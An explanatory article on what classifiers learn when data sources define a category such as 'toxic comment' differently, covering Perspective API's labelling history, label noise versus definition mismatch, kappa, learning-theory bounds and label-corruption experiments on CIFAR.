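# When data sources define a category differently: what AI models learn from conflicting labels

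## How a category becomes a label, and where the meaning can change

Many AI systems sort things into categories. A hospital program marks chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, a website's filter marks comments as toxic or not, and a company's software identifies which records belong to customers. Developers usually build these systems from examples rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. People give each example a category name, called a label, and a learning algorithm fits a model that reproduces the labels and extends them to new cases. Which comments the model marks as toxic therefore depends on how people applied the word "toxic" to the examples.

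Different groups of people can apply the same category differently. Two datasets have a definition mismatch when they use the same label name but different rules for applying it, and a developer who wants more data may combine them into one training set. A mismatch can also arise with a single dataset, when its rule differs from the intended concept, which is the category that the people who commission or use the model have in mind. The question is what a model learns from such labels, and how far that can be from what anyone meant.

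A classifier, the simplest kind of model discussed here, uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input into a score for each category. Training compares the scores with the label on each example and changes the numbers to reduce the difference. The algorithm has access only to the labels, not to the rule people followed in assigning them.

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so it picks up how writers use "toxic" before anyone gives it a label. Developers then train it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies, and those ratings are also labels. A user can define "toxic" in the prompt, but *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) points out that this definition may not match the concept the model has already learned.

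### From an idea to a trained model

Social scientists have for decades measured concepts that can't be observed directly, such as ideology and democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt that field's vocabulary for AI. The background concept is the loose cluster of meanings that a word carries. The systematized concept is an explicit definition chosen from that cluster for a purpose. The measurement instrument is whatever applies the definition in practice, including the guidelines, the raters and the rule for combining their answers. The instrument produces measurements, which in a training set are the labels.

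The category "toxic comment" went through all of these stages at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that other programs could call to score text for toxicity. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and closes at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. In their account, the meaning of "toxic comment" shifts at nearly every stage.

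The project began with a concern that harassment drives people out of conversations. As a background concept, toxicity is much broader. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) lists earlier researchers' definitions, which range from threats and sexual harassment to any text that might offend its recipient. On the public page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment more narrowly, as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Read strictly, this definition excludes a vicious remark that keeps people in the discussion. Such remarks are common enough to matter. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

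The instructions for raters then loosened the definition. In the published version, a comment has to be both rude (or disrespectful, or unreasonable) and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling scheme required only one of the two. A crude joke among friends that bothers nobody meets the labelling scheme's definition but not the published one, so the model trained on labels that did not match the definition its users could read.

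Raters answered on a short scale, one version of which, reproduced in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), had the options "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic". Several raters' answers must then be combined into one label. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) uses Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, and counts a comment as toxic when at least half its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". Those raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it replied to.

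*Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used another rule for Wikipedia comments with about ten raters each. It labeled a comment toxic if more than two raters voted "toxic" and the toxic votes outnumbered the healthy votes. Suppose three of ten raters choose "toxic", two choose "healthy" and five choose "neither". The comment is toxic under this rule but not under the at-least-half rule, even though the raters' answers are the same. The voting rule is part of the operational definition, which is the written or unwritten rule that decides which cases in a data source get the label.

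Training can change the meaning again. For *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained Jigsaw classifiers on 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments. They found that early versions gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. This would have happened even if every label in the training set had been right.

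A mismatch can arise even after training, without any change to the model. Some researchers reported Perspective's toxicity score as a measure of political incivility or of hate speech (attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion). Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which the scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any cut-off when compared with human coding of incivility. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.

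Social scientists would call this a failure of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the intended concept. Machine learning developers usually test a model by holding back some labelled examples and counting how often the model reproduces their labels. This does not check construct validity, because the held-back labels come from the same labelling scheme as the training labels. A high score shows that the model follows that scheme, whether or not the scheme fits the concept.

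Wallach and colleagues describe several further checks. One is whether the definition covers what matters in the concept. Another is whether the instructions follow the definition, which would reveal the change from "and" to "or". Others test whether the scores agree with another validated measure of the same thing, differ from measures of different things, such as swearing, and predict anything outside the definition, such as complaints to moderators. A measure that passes these checks in one setting may fail them in another.

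Such checks are far from universal. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard datasets and scoring methods for comparing models. More than half relied on a contested definition or had none, and slightly under half had no reported validation.

### Noise, disagreement and mismatch

When people who work with data complain of "bad labels", they can mean at least three different problems, and confusing them leads to the wrong fix.

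Label noise means labels that are wrong by the source's own definition, as when a labeller misses a pedestrian in a street scene. Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowd workers recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and put missing or inaccurate labels at 18%. Text datasets have noise too. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) examined 106 cases where ChatGPT and the human labels differed, and found that 46 involved mistakes by the human labellers. The way to fix noise is to recheck the data. Automatic error detectors can help decide where to look, but even the best ones in Penquitt's test missed up to 66% of the errors.

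Annotator disagreement occurs when people following the same instructions label the same example differently. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Rechecking the labels will not resolve this disagreement, because nobody made a mistake. Someone has to decide whether to keep all the answers, use the majority label, or give some people's judgement more weight.

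Noise and disagreement look alike in a spreadsheet, so statisticians try to pull them apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error from the item being hard or ambiguous, ρᵢ is the annotator's persistent error (from a lack of medical training, for example), and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary error, such as a slip when tired. Large values of β and ρ point to the items and annotators, respectively, that need attention. For value-laden tasks, they replace the single μ with a separate truth for each annotator, which makes it less clear that averaging makes sense.

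*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections of human preferences between language model answers, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public collections have either one annotator per example or a single merged label, so the disagreement is lost before training starts.

Definition mismatch can occur even when labellers make no mistakes and all agree. The 2020 software-engineering study counts a conversation as toxic if it contains any of seven things, including flirtation and swearing. "Damn, the tests finally pass" is toxic under that rule but harmless under Jigsaw's. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) describes a dataset from the company Surge AI that used no strict definition and asked people to mark what they "personally found toxic". Rechecking these labels or adding more raters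 would confirm them all. In Chew and colleagues' sum, a new definition changes μ itself. The only useful response is to compare the rules, decide which one fits the purpose, and relabel or set aside the cases where they give different labels.

In real datasets, it is not always clear whether a label is a mistake or reflects a different definition of the category. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that about 10.5% of labels were wrong overall, but 31% were wrong among letters. Of the letters that the auditors relabelled, 84% became memos, although by the auditors' own criteria the line between letter and memo is often unclear. The audit counts these labels as errors, but it is just as possible that the original labeller drew the line somewhere else.

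Raters also disagree about concrete objects. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, collected 10,668 image-label pairs, and for 38.5% of them fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on any answer. Contestants had chosen pairs they expected machines to get wrong, so raters would disagree much less about ordinary photographs. Whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird depends on what the label is for.

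### How two definitions can relate

We can treat each operational definition as a function that takes any input and returns a label. Two such functions can be related in four ways.

Two definitions of a category can cover the same cases even if their wording differs. For example, "aged 18 or over" and "has had an eighteenth birthday" describe the same adults. One definition can also contain the other, as a weekend that starts on Friday evening includes all of Saturday and Sunday. Definitions can partly overlap. A cook and a botanist both count apples as fruit, but only the botanist counts tomatoes and only the cook counts rhubarb. Finally, two definitions can have no cases in common, as with "football" in Dallas and "football" in Liverpool, which are different sports.

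Most of the toxicity examples fall in the middle two relations. Jigsaw's "and" definition, for instance, is nested inside its "or" scheme. But descriptions of these relations can mislead. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes "offensive" as narrower than "toxic", which suggests nesting. Yet the same entry gives harsh but rational criticism as an example of something offensive and not toxic, so the two categories overlap. One can check by looking for cases that fit each category but not the other.

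Those cases make up the disputed region, the set of inputs to which two definitions give different labels. In symbols, for labelling functions *f* and *g*, this is every *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). With nested definitions, the region is the part of the larger category outside the smaller one. With overlapping definitions, it has two parts, the tomatoes and the rhubarb.

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) give an example from political science in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests, excludes labour strikes under its 2024 definition, while the event-coding scheme CAMEO includes them, so the same events can produce different counts of "protests". The Consortium had also revised its definition since 2021, so data from a single source may follow different definitions.

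How often two labeling rules disagree depends on the data, even when the rules stay the same. Suppose friendly swearing makes up 1% of comments on a gardening forum and 20% in a gaming chat. The software-engineering rule and Jigsaw's rule label friendly swearing differently, so they disagree on at least 1% of the forum comments and at least 20% of the chat comments.

### Kappa, and what it leaves out

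Researchers commonly report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the labellers agree on every item.

Suppose two sources label the same 100 comments. One uses a broad rule and marks 20 as toxic. The other uses a narrow rule and marks 10, all among those 20. They agree on 90 comments, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. If each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, both would have marked 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of the comments as toxic and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 as not toxic, so *p*ₑ = 0.74. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62.

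Now take two people who share one rule and are both a little careless. Each marks 15 comments, and they coincide on 10.

| | Broad rule and narrow rule | Two careless labellers, one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both say toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first says toxic | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says toxic | 0 | 5 |
| Neither says toxic | 80 | 80 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The two kappas are almost identical, but the patterns of disagreement differ. In the left column, every disagreement runs in the same direction, as happens when one definition is nested inside the other, while in the right column the disagreements are scattered. Many papers report only the kappa, but this difference is visible only in the full table.

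Labels can differ systematically even when kappa is much higher. Yue studied whether comments grow more toxic deeper in a reply thread. By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level. Yue proved that a labeller could agree with the crowd at a kappa of 0.9 and flag exactly as many comments, yet produce labels that show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

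## What mathematics says about learning from conflicting labels

Disagreement that follows a pattern, like that of Yue's labeller, also matters when an algorithm learns from the labels. Mathematicians have mostly studied a simpler version of this problem, in which every input has one true label and some process corrupts part of the labels before training.

The main quantity is risk, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. True risk counts mistakes against the true labels. Noisy risk counts disagreements with the dataset's labels, the only labels available for training. The Bayes classifier, the best possible one, gives each input its most probable label. The question is whether the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest true risk.

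### Random noise

In a 2014 survey, Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen classified label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. When noise is "completely at random", every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, as with a clerk's typing errors. When it is "at random", the chance depends on the true class. For example, raters may overlook a third of toxic comments but rarely flag a harmless one. When it is "not at random", the chance depends on the example itself, since a sarcastic remark is easier to mislabel than a plain insult. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, instead uses "not at random" only when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, and counts random errors that depend on the example as "at random". Plainer names for the three types in the 2014 survey are uniform, class-dependent and example-dependent noise.

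Uniform noise does surprisingly little harm. Suppose each label flips with probability *r*, below one half, and a classifier has true risk *R*. The classifier can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − *r*)*R*, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which has probability *r*(1 − *R*). Adding these gives

noisy risk = (1 − *r*)*R* + *r*(1 − *R*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*R*

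Since 1 − 2*r* is positive, a classifier with lower true risk always has lower noisy risk. At *r* = 8%, a perfect classifier has a noisy risk of 8%, and one with a true risk of 5% has a noisy risk of 12.2%. Given enough data, an algorithm that picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels therefore picks the one with the lowest true risk. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published this result in 1988, and Diochnos points out that it holds even if no available classifier is perfect.

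Learning from noisier labels takes more data. In the standard guarantee, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2*r*)², where *r* is the noise rate. This factor is about 1.4 at 8% noise and 25 at 40%, and at 50% no amount of data is enough.

The formula can also be used to estimate the noise. If a perfect classifier is available, the lowest achievable noisy risk is *r* itself. If the noise is uniform, a developer whose best model levels off at 92% on held-back labels can therefore conclude that 8% of the labels are wrong and that the model is better than its score. But a model can also level off at 92% because two sources define the category differently.

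### Two definitions in one training set

Suppose sources A and B both label comments from the same gaming chat. A supplies 60% of the training data and B 40%. Their rules for "toxic" are the same except that A counts friendly swearing and B does not, and friendly swearing makes up 20% of the comments. Each source applies its own rule without mistakes, and nothing in a comment shows which source labelled it.

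The label is certain outside the disputed region, but a comment inside it has a 60% chance of being labelled "toxic", because that is the chance that A labelled it. The classifier has to give one answer per comment, and "toxic" matches the label more often, so the best classifier answers "toxic" for every friendly swearing comment. B's 40% of the data has no effect on its answers.

On pooled test data, this classifier is wrong only when a friendly comment with swearing came from B, which happens 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of the time, so its accuracy is 92%. Its accuracy is 100% measured against A's concept and 80% against B's. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change any of these three figures.

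The classifier's confidence is misleading too. "Damn, the tests finally pass" is a clear case under both rules, but a model with accurate probabilities would give it a 60% chance of being toxic, as if it were borderline, because A supplied 60% of the data. If B doubled its contribution, A's share would drop to 43% and the best classifier would switch to B's rule on every such comment, even though neither source had changed its rule.

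Here is the same mixture beside a dataset with one definition and 8% uniform noise.

| | One definition, 8% uniform noise | A and B pooled 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on pooled held-back labels | 92% | 92% |
| Score against the intended concept | 100% | 100% if it is A's, 80% if it is B's |
| Score on each source's own labels | 92% for every source | 100% for A, 80% for B |
| Confidence | 92% on every comment | 60% on friendly swearing, 100% elsewhere |

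A developer who looks only at the top row can't tell these apart. Splitting the test score by source would distinguish them, if someone recorded each label's source.

The pooled score is also a weak guide to which definition a model has learned. A classifier that followed B everywhere would score 88%, four points below the best, although it would contradict A on a fifth of all comments. If the shares were 51% and 49%, classifiers that followed A and B would score 90.2% and 89.8%, and a test set of a thousand comments would be too small to tell them apart reliably.

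All of this assumes that the classifier answers "toxic" whenever the probability passes 50%. Platforms often use other cut-offs. A platform that removed only comments scoring above 70% would leave friendly swearing up, and so would apply B's rule using a model trained mostly on A's labels. This works because A also calls toxic everything that B does. Comments that both sources call toxic score 100%, friendly swearing scores 60% and everything else scores 0%, so a cut-off can reproduce either definition. If the definitions only partly overlapped, comments that only A calls toxic would score 60% and comments that only B calls toxic would score 40%, so no cut-off could reproduce B's rule.

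### When the input gives away its source

Real datasets rarely draw on identical inputs. Suppose that A labelled comments from a software site, full of code and version numbers, and B labelled comments from a newspaper. A flexible model can do better than follow the majority by learning A's rule for comments that look like software discussions and B's rule for comments that look like replies to news. Its pooled test score then rises to 100%.

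Despite its perfect score, the model labels the same friendly swear word toxic next to a line of code and harmless next to a remark about the election, although nobody decided that it should. On a third site, such as a cooking forum, the label depends on which source the comment resembles. Test data from the original two sources would never reveal this.

A developer can also tell the model where each example came from. In *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, Deng and Qiao (2024) studied *n* sources that use only *k* different definitions between them. They add the source's identity to the input, so that one model can contain all *k* definitions and a list of which source uses which. Training a separate model for each source takes a number of examples proportional to *nd*, where *d* measures how complicated the possible definitions are. Their method needs on the order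 of *kd* log(*n*/*k*) + *n* log *n*. For 100 sources, two definitions and *d* = 1,000, that is roughly 8,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for separate models, ignoring constant factors.

But working out which sources share a definition can be hard. Deng and Qiao proved that with three or more definitions the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The problem is like colouring a map with only *k* colours, where each colour stands for a definition and sources that no single rule can fit must get different colours. This difficulty goes away if all the sources label the same kinds of input. Even then, anyone using the finished model on a new site has to say which definition should apply there.

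Some developers take the opposite approach and remove whatever distinguishes one source from another, hoping that the model will then work on new data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small example in which this makes the model worse. One population consists of numbers between −1 and 0, which are positive cases if they exceed −½. The other consists of numbers between 1 and 2, which are positive if they are below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both perfectly. Shifting both populations to run from 0 to 1 makes them look identical, but it also removes the difference in location that let one rule fit both. Their labels are then opposite at every point, so any classifier's error rates on the two populations add up to 100%.

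Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a method of this kind to three collections of digit images. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. They attribute the fall to different proportions of each digit in the collections, so the result illustrates the danger of forced matching more than it illustrates mismatched definitions.

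### A bound on the error under another definition

The same paper has a general formula for how badly a model can do when it moves from a source population *S* to a target population *T*. For any classifier *h*,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + *d*(*S*, *T*) + min{E_S|*f*_S − *f*_T|, E_T|*f*_S − *f*_T|}

The left side is the error on the target. On the right, ε_S(*h*) is the error on the source, and *d*(*S*, *T*) measures the distance between the two sets of inputs as the largest gap in how often they fall into any group that models of the given type can pick out. The last term is the distance between the labelling functions. For definitions that give yes-or-no answers, it is the share of inputs in the disputed region, measured in whichever population makes that share smaller. A nonzero last term means concept shift, a change in the correct label for a given input, as happens between some chest X-ray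 datasets.

In the gaming chat, a model that has learned A's rule perfectly has no error on A's labels, and the inputs are the same for both sources. The bound on its error under B's definition is 0 + 0 + 0.20, which equals its actual error.

The total is the same for a model trained on the pooled data. The model follows A, so its error on the pooled labels is 0.08. Friendly swearing has a 0.6 probability of being labelled "toxic" in the pooled data and 0 in B's, so the labelling functions are 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 apart, which brings the total to 0.20. Adding B's data makes part of the disagreement with B appear as training error, but a model that follows A is no closer to B's concept than before.

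The difference between the inputs can also make up most of the total. On the gardening forum from earlier, friendly swearing made up 1% of comments. If a developer trains a model there on A's labels and then uses it in the gaming chat under B's definition, the last term is only 0.01, because the formula takes the smaller of the two measurements. But the inputs differ by 0.19, the increase in friendly swearing, so the total is again 0.20 if nothing else changes. A developer who compared the two definitions only on the forum would find 99% agreement, even though the definitions agree on only 80% of comments in the chat.

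Zhao and colleagues built on a 2007 bound by Shai Ben-David and others. Its last term is instead the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve on both populations. In the chat example this is also 0.20, since any answer about friendly swearing is wrong under one definition. The combined error depends on the type of model and is usually intractable to compute. The newer term is easier to interpret and, in principle, easier to estimate, by having B's labellers relabel a random sample of A's inputs and counting how often their labels differ from the originals.

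Developers can also give the sources unequal weight in training. In *Best-Effort Adaptation*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) analysed the case where someone has a moderate number of labels from the population they care about and many more from another source. Their upper bound on the error in that population is the sum of the weighted training error, a penalty, and terms that mostly shrink as the data grow. The penalty is the total weight on the other source multiplied by the discrepancy between the sources, which is the largest difference in error between them for any available classifier. More data does not reduce the penalty, and for any fixed set of weights, some classifier incurs essentially all of it.

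If B's concept is the goal, the 60% weight on A's data adds a penalty of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, as before. A's data is still worth using, because 80% of its labels are correct. If 600 comments come from A and 400 from B, reducing A's share of the total weight to 30% gives B the majority in the disputed region, so the best classifier matches B's labels. The effective sample is then about 727 comments by the measure that Awasthi and colleagues use, compared with 400 from B alone. Choosing these weights requires knowing which source labelled each comment and which source is right.

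### When noise can and can't be undone

If nobody kept the source records, the pooled data have at least two other explanations. Perhaps A's rule is correct and labellers get friendly swearing wrong 40% of the time, or perhaps B's rule is correct and they get it wrong 60% of the time. With one label per comment, these two explanations and the real one produce exactly the same distribution of comments and labels. The mixture is therefore mathematically a case of example-dependent noise. Experimenters who imitate it by flipping labels according to a rule call it structured noise.

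The most encouraging result for this kind of noise comes from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Let η be the true probability that an input is a positive case, and let *f* be the probability that its label flips. The probability of seeing a positive label is then η(1 − *f*) + (1 − η)*f*, which rearranges to

noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2*f*)(η − ½)

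As long as *f* is below one half, the noisy probability stays on the same side of 50% as the true one. The Bayes classifier is therefore the same for noisy and clean labels, even if *f* varies widely between inputs. In an experiment on handwritten 6s and 7s, Menon and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, concentrating the flips on ambiguous digits. An algorithm suited to such noise still classified about 96% of the clean test digits correctly.

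The result requires that the flip rate depend only on the input and stay below one half everywhere. The model must also be flexible enough to treat each region separately, since errors in one region can distort a rigid model's answers in another. The result concerns plain accuracy. If the platform wants to remove comments with a true probability above 70%, the right cut-off on the noisy scores depends on *f*, and is 54% where *f* is 0.4 and 70% where *f* is zero. For metrics such as F1, the best classifier on noisy labels is generally not the best on clean ones.

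In the 60/40 example, these conditions hold if A is right, because the flip rate is then 0.4, and a model trained on the pooled data will recover A's concept. If B is right, the flip rate is 0.6 and the guarantee no longer applies. Menon and colleagues proved that, even when the conditions hold, excess error on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2*f*) times the excess error on noisy ones, where *f* is the highest flip rate. Here that factor is five, which is why following B's rule instead of A's raises error by only four percentage points on the pooled test but by 20 points against A's concept.

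If label flips can depend on both the input and its true label, no method works in general. Im and Grigas (2023) proved this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* by describing two worlds that no one could tell apart from the data. Each world has three possible inputs, of which one is always positive, one is always negative, and only the third is in doubt. In the optimistic world, the third input is positive 62.5% of the time, and a fifth of its positive labels flip to negative. In the pessimistic world, it is positive 37.5% of the time, and a fifth of its negative labels flip to positive. In both worlds, the third input is therefore labeled positive half the time. The correct answer for that input differs between the two worlds, so an algorithm that has only the labels must guess.

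Im and Grigas used this construction to derive a lower bound on error for methods that learn from noisy labels alone. If the two flip rates at any input can add up to ρ, then for every such method there is some world in which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16. Under the general formula, the worlds above have ρ = 0.4, so the bound is 2.5 percentage points at every sample size. That is small, but the actual excess error may be larger.

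*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) ties the floor more closely to the disputed region. With *K* classes, the unavoidable worst-case excess error is at least (1 − 1/*K*) times the share of inputs on which the best classifiers for noisy and for clean labels may differ. With two classes and a 20% region, the floor is 10%, the same as tossing a coin for every disputed comment. Training on the labels as if they were clean has a worst case of 20% with unlimited data, so no other method can do much better by this standard. The paper's subtitle, "Ignorance Is Bliss", refers to this result. Ignoring the problem is reasonable advice for noise, and it worked very well on a benchmark of mislabelled photographs, but it would be dangerous advice for conflicting definitions. Ignoring the conflict is close to optimal only because the labels contain nothing that could settle it.

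Even the simpler class-dependent noise can make the right answer impossible to learn from the data. If a developer knows how often each class's labels flip, standard corrections recover the Bayes classifier. *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that without those rates, the data don't determine the Bayes classifier, even if the developer knows how common each class is. The only exception is when there are two classes and both are equally common.

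Toxicity is a good example because toxic comments are the minority. Suppose 20% of comments are truly toxic and 20% are labelled toxic, and the chance of a toxic label ranges from 10% to 60% depending on the comment. One possible explanation is that the labels contain no noise, in which case a comment should count as toxic when its chance of a toxic label is above 50%. Another is that labellers flag 10% of harmless comments and miss 40% of toxic ones. These mistakes balance, so the total stays at 20%, but the right cut-off falls to 35%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, yet a comment that people would label toxic 40% of the time is harmless under the first and toxic under the second.

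Collecting several labels per example can help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) treats each noisy label as a draw from a mixture, with one component for each possible true class, and shows that the mixture has a unique solution if and only if every example has at least 2*C* − 1 labels, where *C* is the number of classes. A yes-or-no category needs three labels per example. A collection with 1,000 image categories would need 1,999 per image, so the paper proposes using labels from similar images instead. The solution is unique only up to swapping the names of the classes, so the labels can show, for example, that there are two groups but not which one is "toxic". People usually decide which is which by assuming that labellers are right more often than wrong.

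Extra labels are less useful when the conflict is between definitions. If all three labels on a comment come from the same source, they agree perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues' mixture would then show no noise and a 60% chance that friendly swearing is truly toxic. If each label comes from a randomly chosen source, the three labels often differ, but in the same pattern as labels from independent labellers who each say "toxic" 60% of the time. The labels don't identify the intended concept in either case.

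Comparing sources with a majority vote has the same weakness. *ALIVE* (2026) proves that a source's rate of disagreement with the majority can differ from its true error rate by up to the majority's own error rate. If a third source, C, uses A's rule, then B disagrees with the majority on 20% of comments and looks unreliable. But if B's definition is the intended one, B's labels are all correct, and A and C are wrong on all of those comments. If all the sources share an error, comparing them won't reveal it.

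### Without a single true label

Most of these results assume that each input has a true label, or at least a true probability for each label, and that noisy labels are departures from it. When A and B both apply their own rules correctly, that assumption and others fail in the disputed region.

When A and B define a category differently, a classifier has two true risks, one measured against A's concept and the other against B's. In the chat example, these two error rates always add up to at least 20%. Following A gives 0% error against A and 20% against B, following B gives the reverse, and tossing a coin for friendly swearing gives 10% against each. Better algorithms can remove mistakes on the other 80% of comments, but on the disputed 20% they can only move error from one definition to the other, so choosing between these options means deciding what the model is for.

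The condition that labels flip less than half the time also changes meaning when sources define a category differently. With noisy labels, it means only that labellers do better than a coin toss, but here it means that the larger source has the right definition. There is little reason to expect this, because source sizes usually depend on budgets and on what data was easy to get.

Uniform noise theory also assumes that errors are independent of one another and of the input. If B is wrong about friendly swearing, it mislabels every example in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel these errors as it would cancel independent errors.

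The intended concept may also match neither source. Suppose the chat's owners think friendly swearing is fine between friends but not towards new players, who receive a quarter of it. A's labels are wrong on 15% of all comments and B's on 5%. The pooled model adopts A's definition, the worse of the two, because A is larger. Reweighting the sources could reduce the model's error rate to B's 5%. To reduce it further, someone would have to record who each comment was addressed to and relabel the friendly swearing.

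## Experiments that change the labels or the definition on purpose

Theory predicts that random label errors do little damage, and that a model reproduces consistent errors once they outnumber the correct labels. Researchers can test both predictions by adding errors to clean data themselves, because they then know which labels are wrong and why.

### Random and consistent errors in image labels

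Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. In some runs, they changed some of the labels to a random wrong class. In others, they changed them to the next class on the list, so a mislabelled airplane was always labelled an automobile. They trained longer when they added more errors, so that every model saw the same number of correct labels. This table gives accuracy on uncorrupted test labels.

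| Share of training labels corrupted | CIFAR-10, random class | CIFAR-10, next class | CIFAR-100, random class | CIFAR-100, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.30% | 94.17% | 78.96% | 75.54% |
| 9% | 95.11% | 94.15% | 77.33% | 75.83% |
| 23% | 90.18% | 91.28% | 67.68% | 74.05% |
| 33% | 89.19% | 87.99% | 63.71% | 62.44% |
| 50% | 85.35% | 40.72% | 61.65% | 33.39% |

Consistent errors did about as much harm as random ones when up to a third of the labels were wrong, though they did less harm when 23% were wrong. Accuracy collapsed when half the labels were wrong.

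Peng and Jin explain the collapse through gradients. A gradient is the set of small adjustments to the model's numbers that would make it fit an example better, and training averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Randomly wrong labels produce unrelated adjustments that mostly cancel, but labels that are all wrong in the same way produce similar adjustments that add up and move the model towards a different answer.

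Peng and Jin took measurements for only the first half of this explanation, on a different kind of model, and did not measure gradients for consistent errors. Using an untrained copy of GPT-2, a small language model, they replaced some of the words it had to predict with random ones and compared the directions of the gradients. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, pairs of clean examples averaged 0.52 and pairs of corrupted examples 0.001. At 50% corruption, doubling the batch from four examples to eight nearly doubled the size of the clean examples' combined gradient, while that of the corrupted examples grew by less than half.

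The label counts, not cancellation, explain why accuracy held up at 33% and collapsed at 50%. When a third of the labels are wrong, the correct class still outnumbers the next class by two to one, but at 50% the two are tied. Random errors at the same 50% rate don't produce a tie in CIFAR-10, because they leave the correct class with half the labels and each of the nine wrong classes with under 6%. A model that had learned the tied labels perfectly and chose between the two classes at random would be right half the time, which is not far above what Peng and Jin observed. Their experiment didn't go past 50%, but mathematically, the best classifier beyond that point would use the shifted names.

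More data helps against random errors. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was 73.8% with clean labels. When half the labels were randomly wrong, it was 74.8% with longer training and 71.1% without it. Peng and Jin tested consistent errors only on the two smaller collections, but more data would not help a model choose between two labels that are equally common.

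These flips only partly resemble a shifted definition. The corrupted data are exactly what a developer would get by pooling two sources, one that names the classes correctly and one that always uses the next name on the list. But those sources would disagree about every photograph. In real mismatches, the sources agree on most inputs, and the disputed ones have something in common, such as friendly swearing. Peng and Jin's errors hit photographs at random within each class, whereas no real definition of "automobile" would include a random selection of airplanes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the sources' shares matter, but provides little evidence about cases where two sources place a category's boundary differently.

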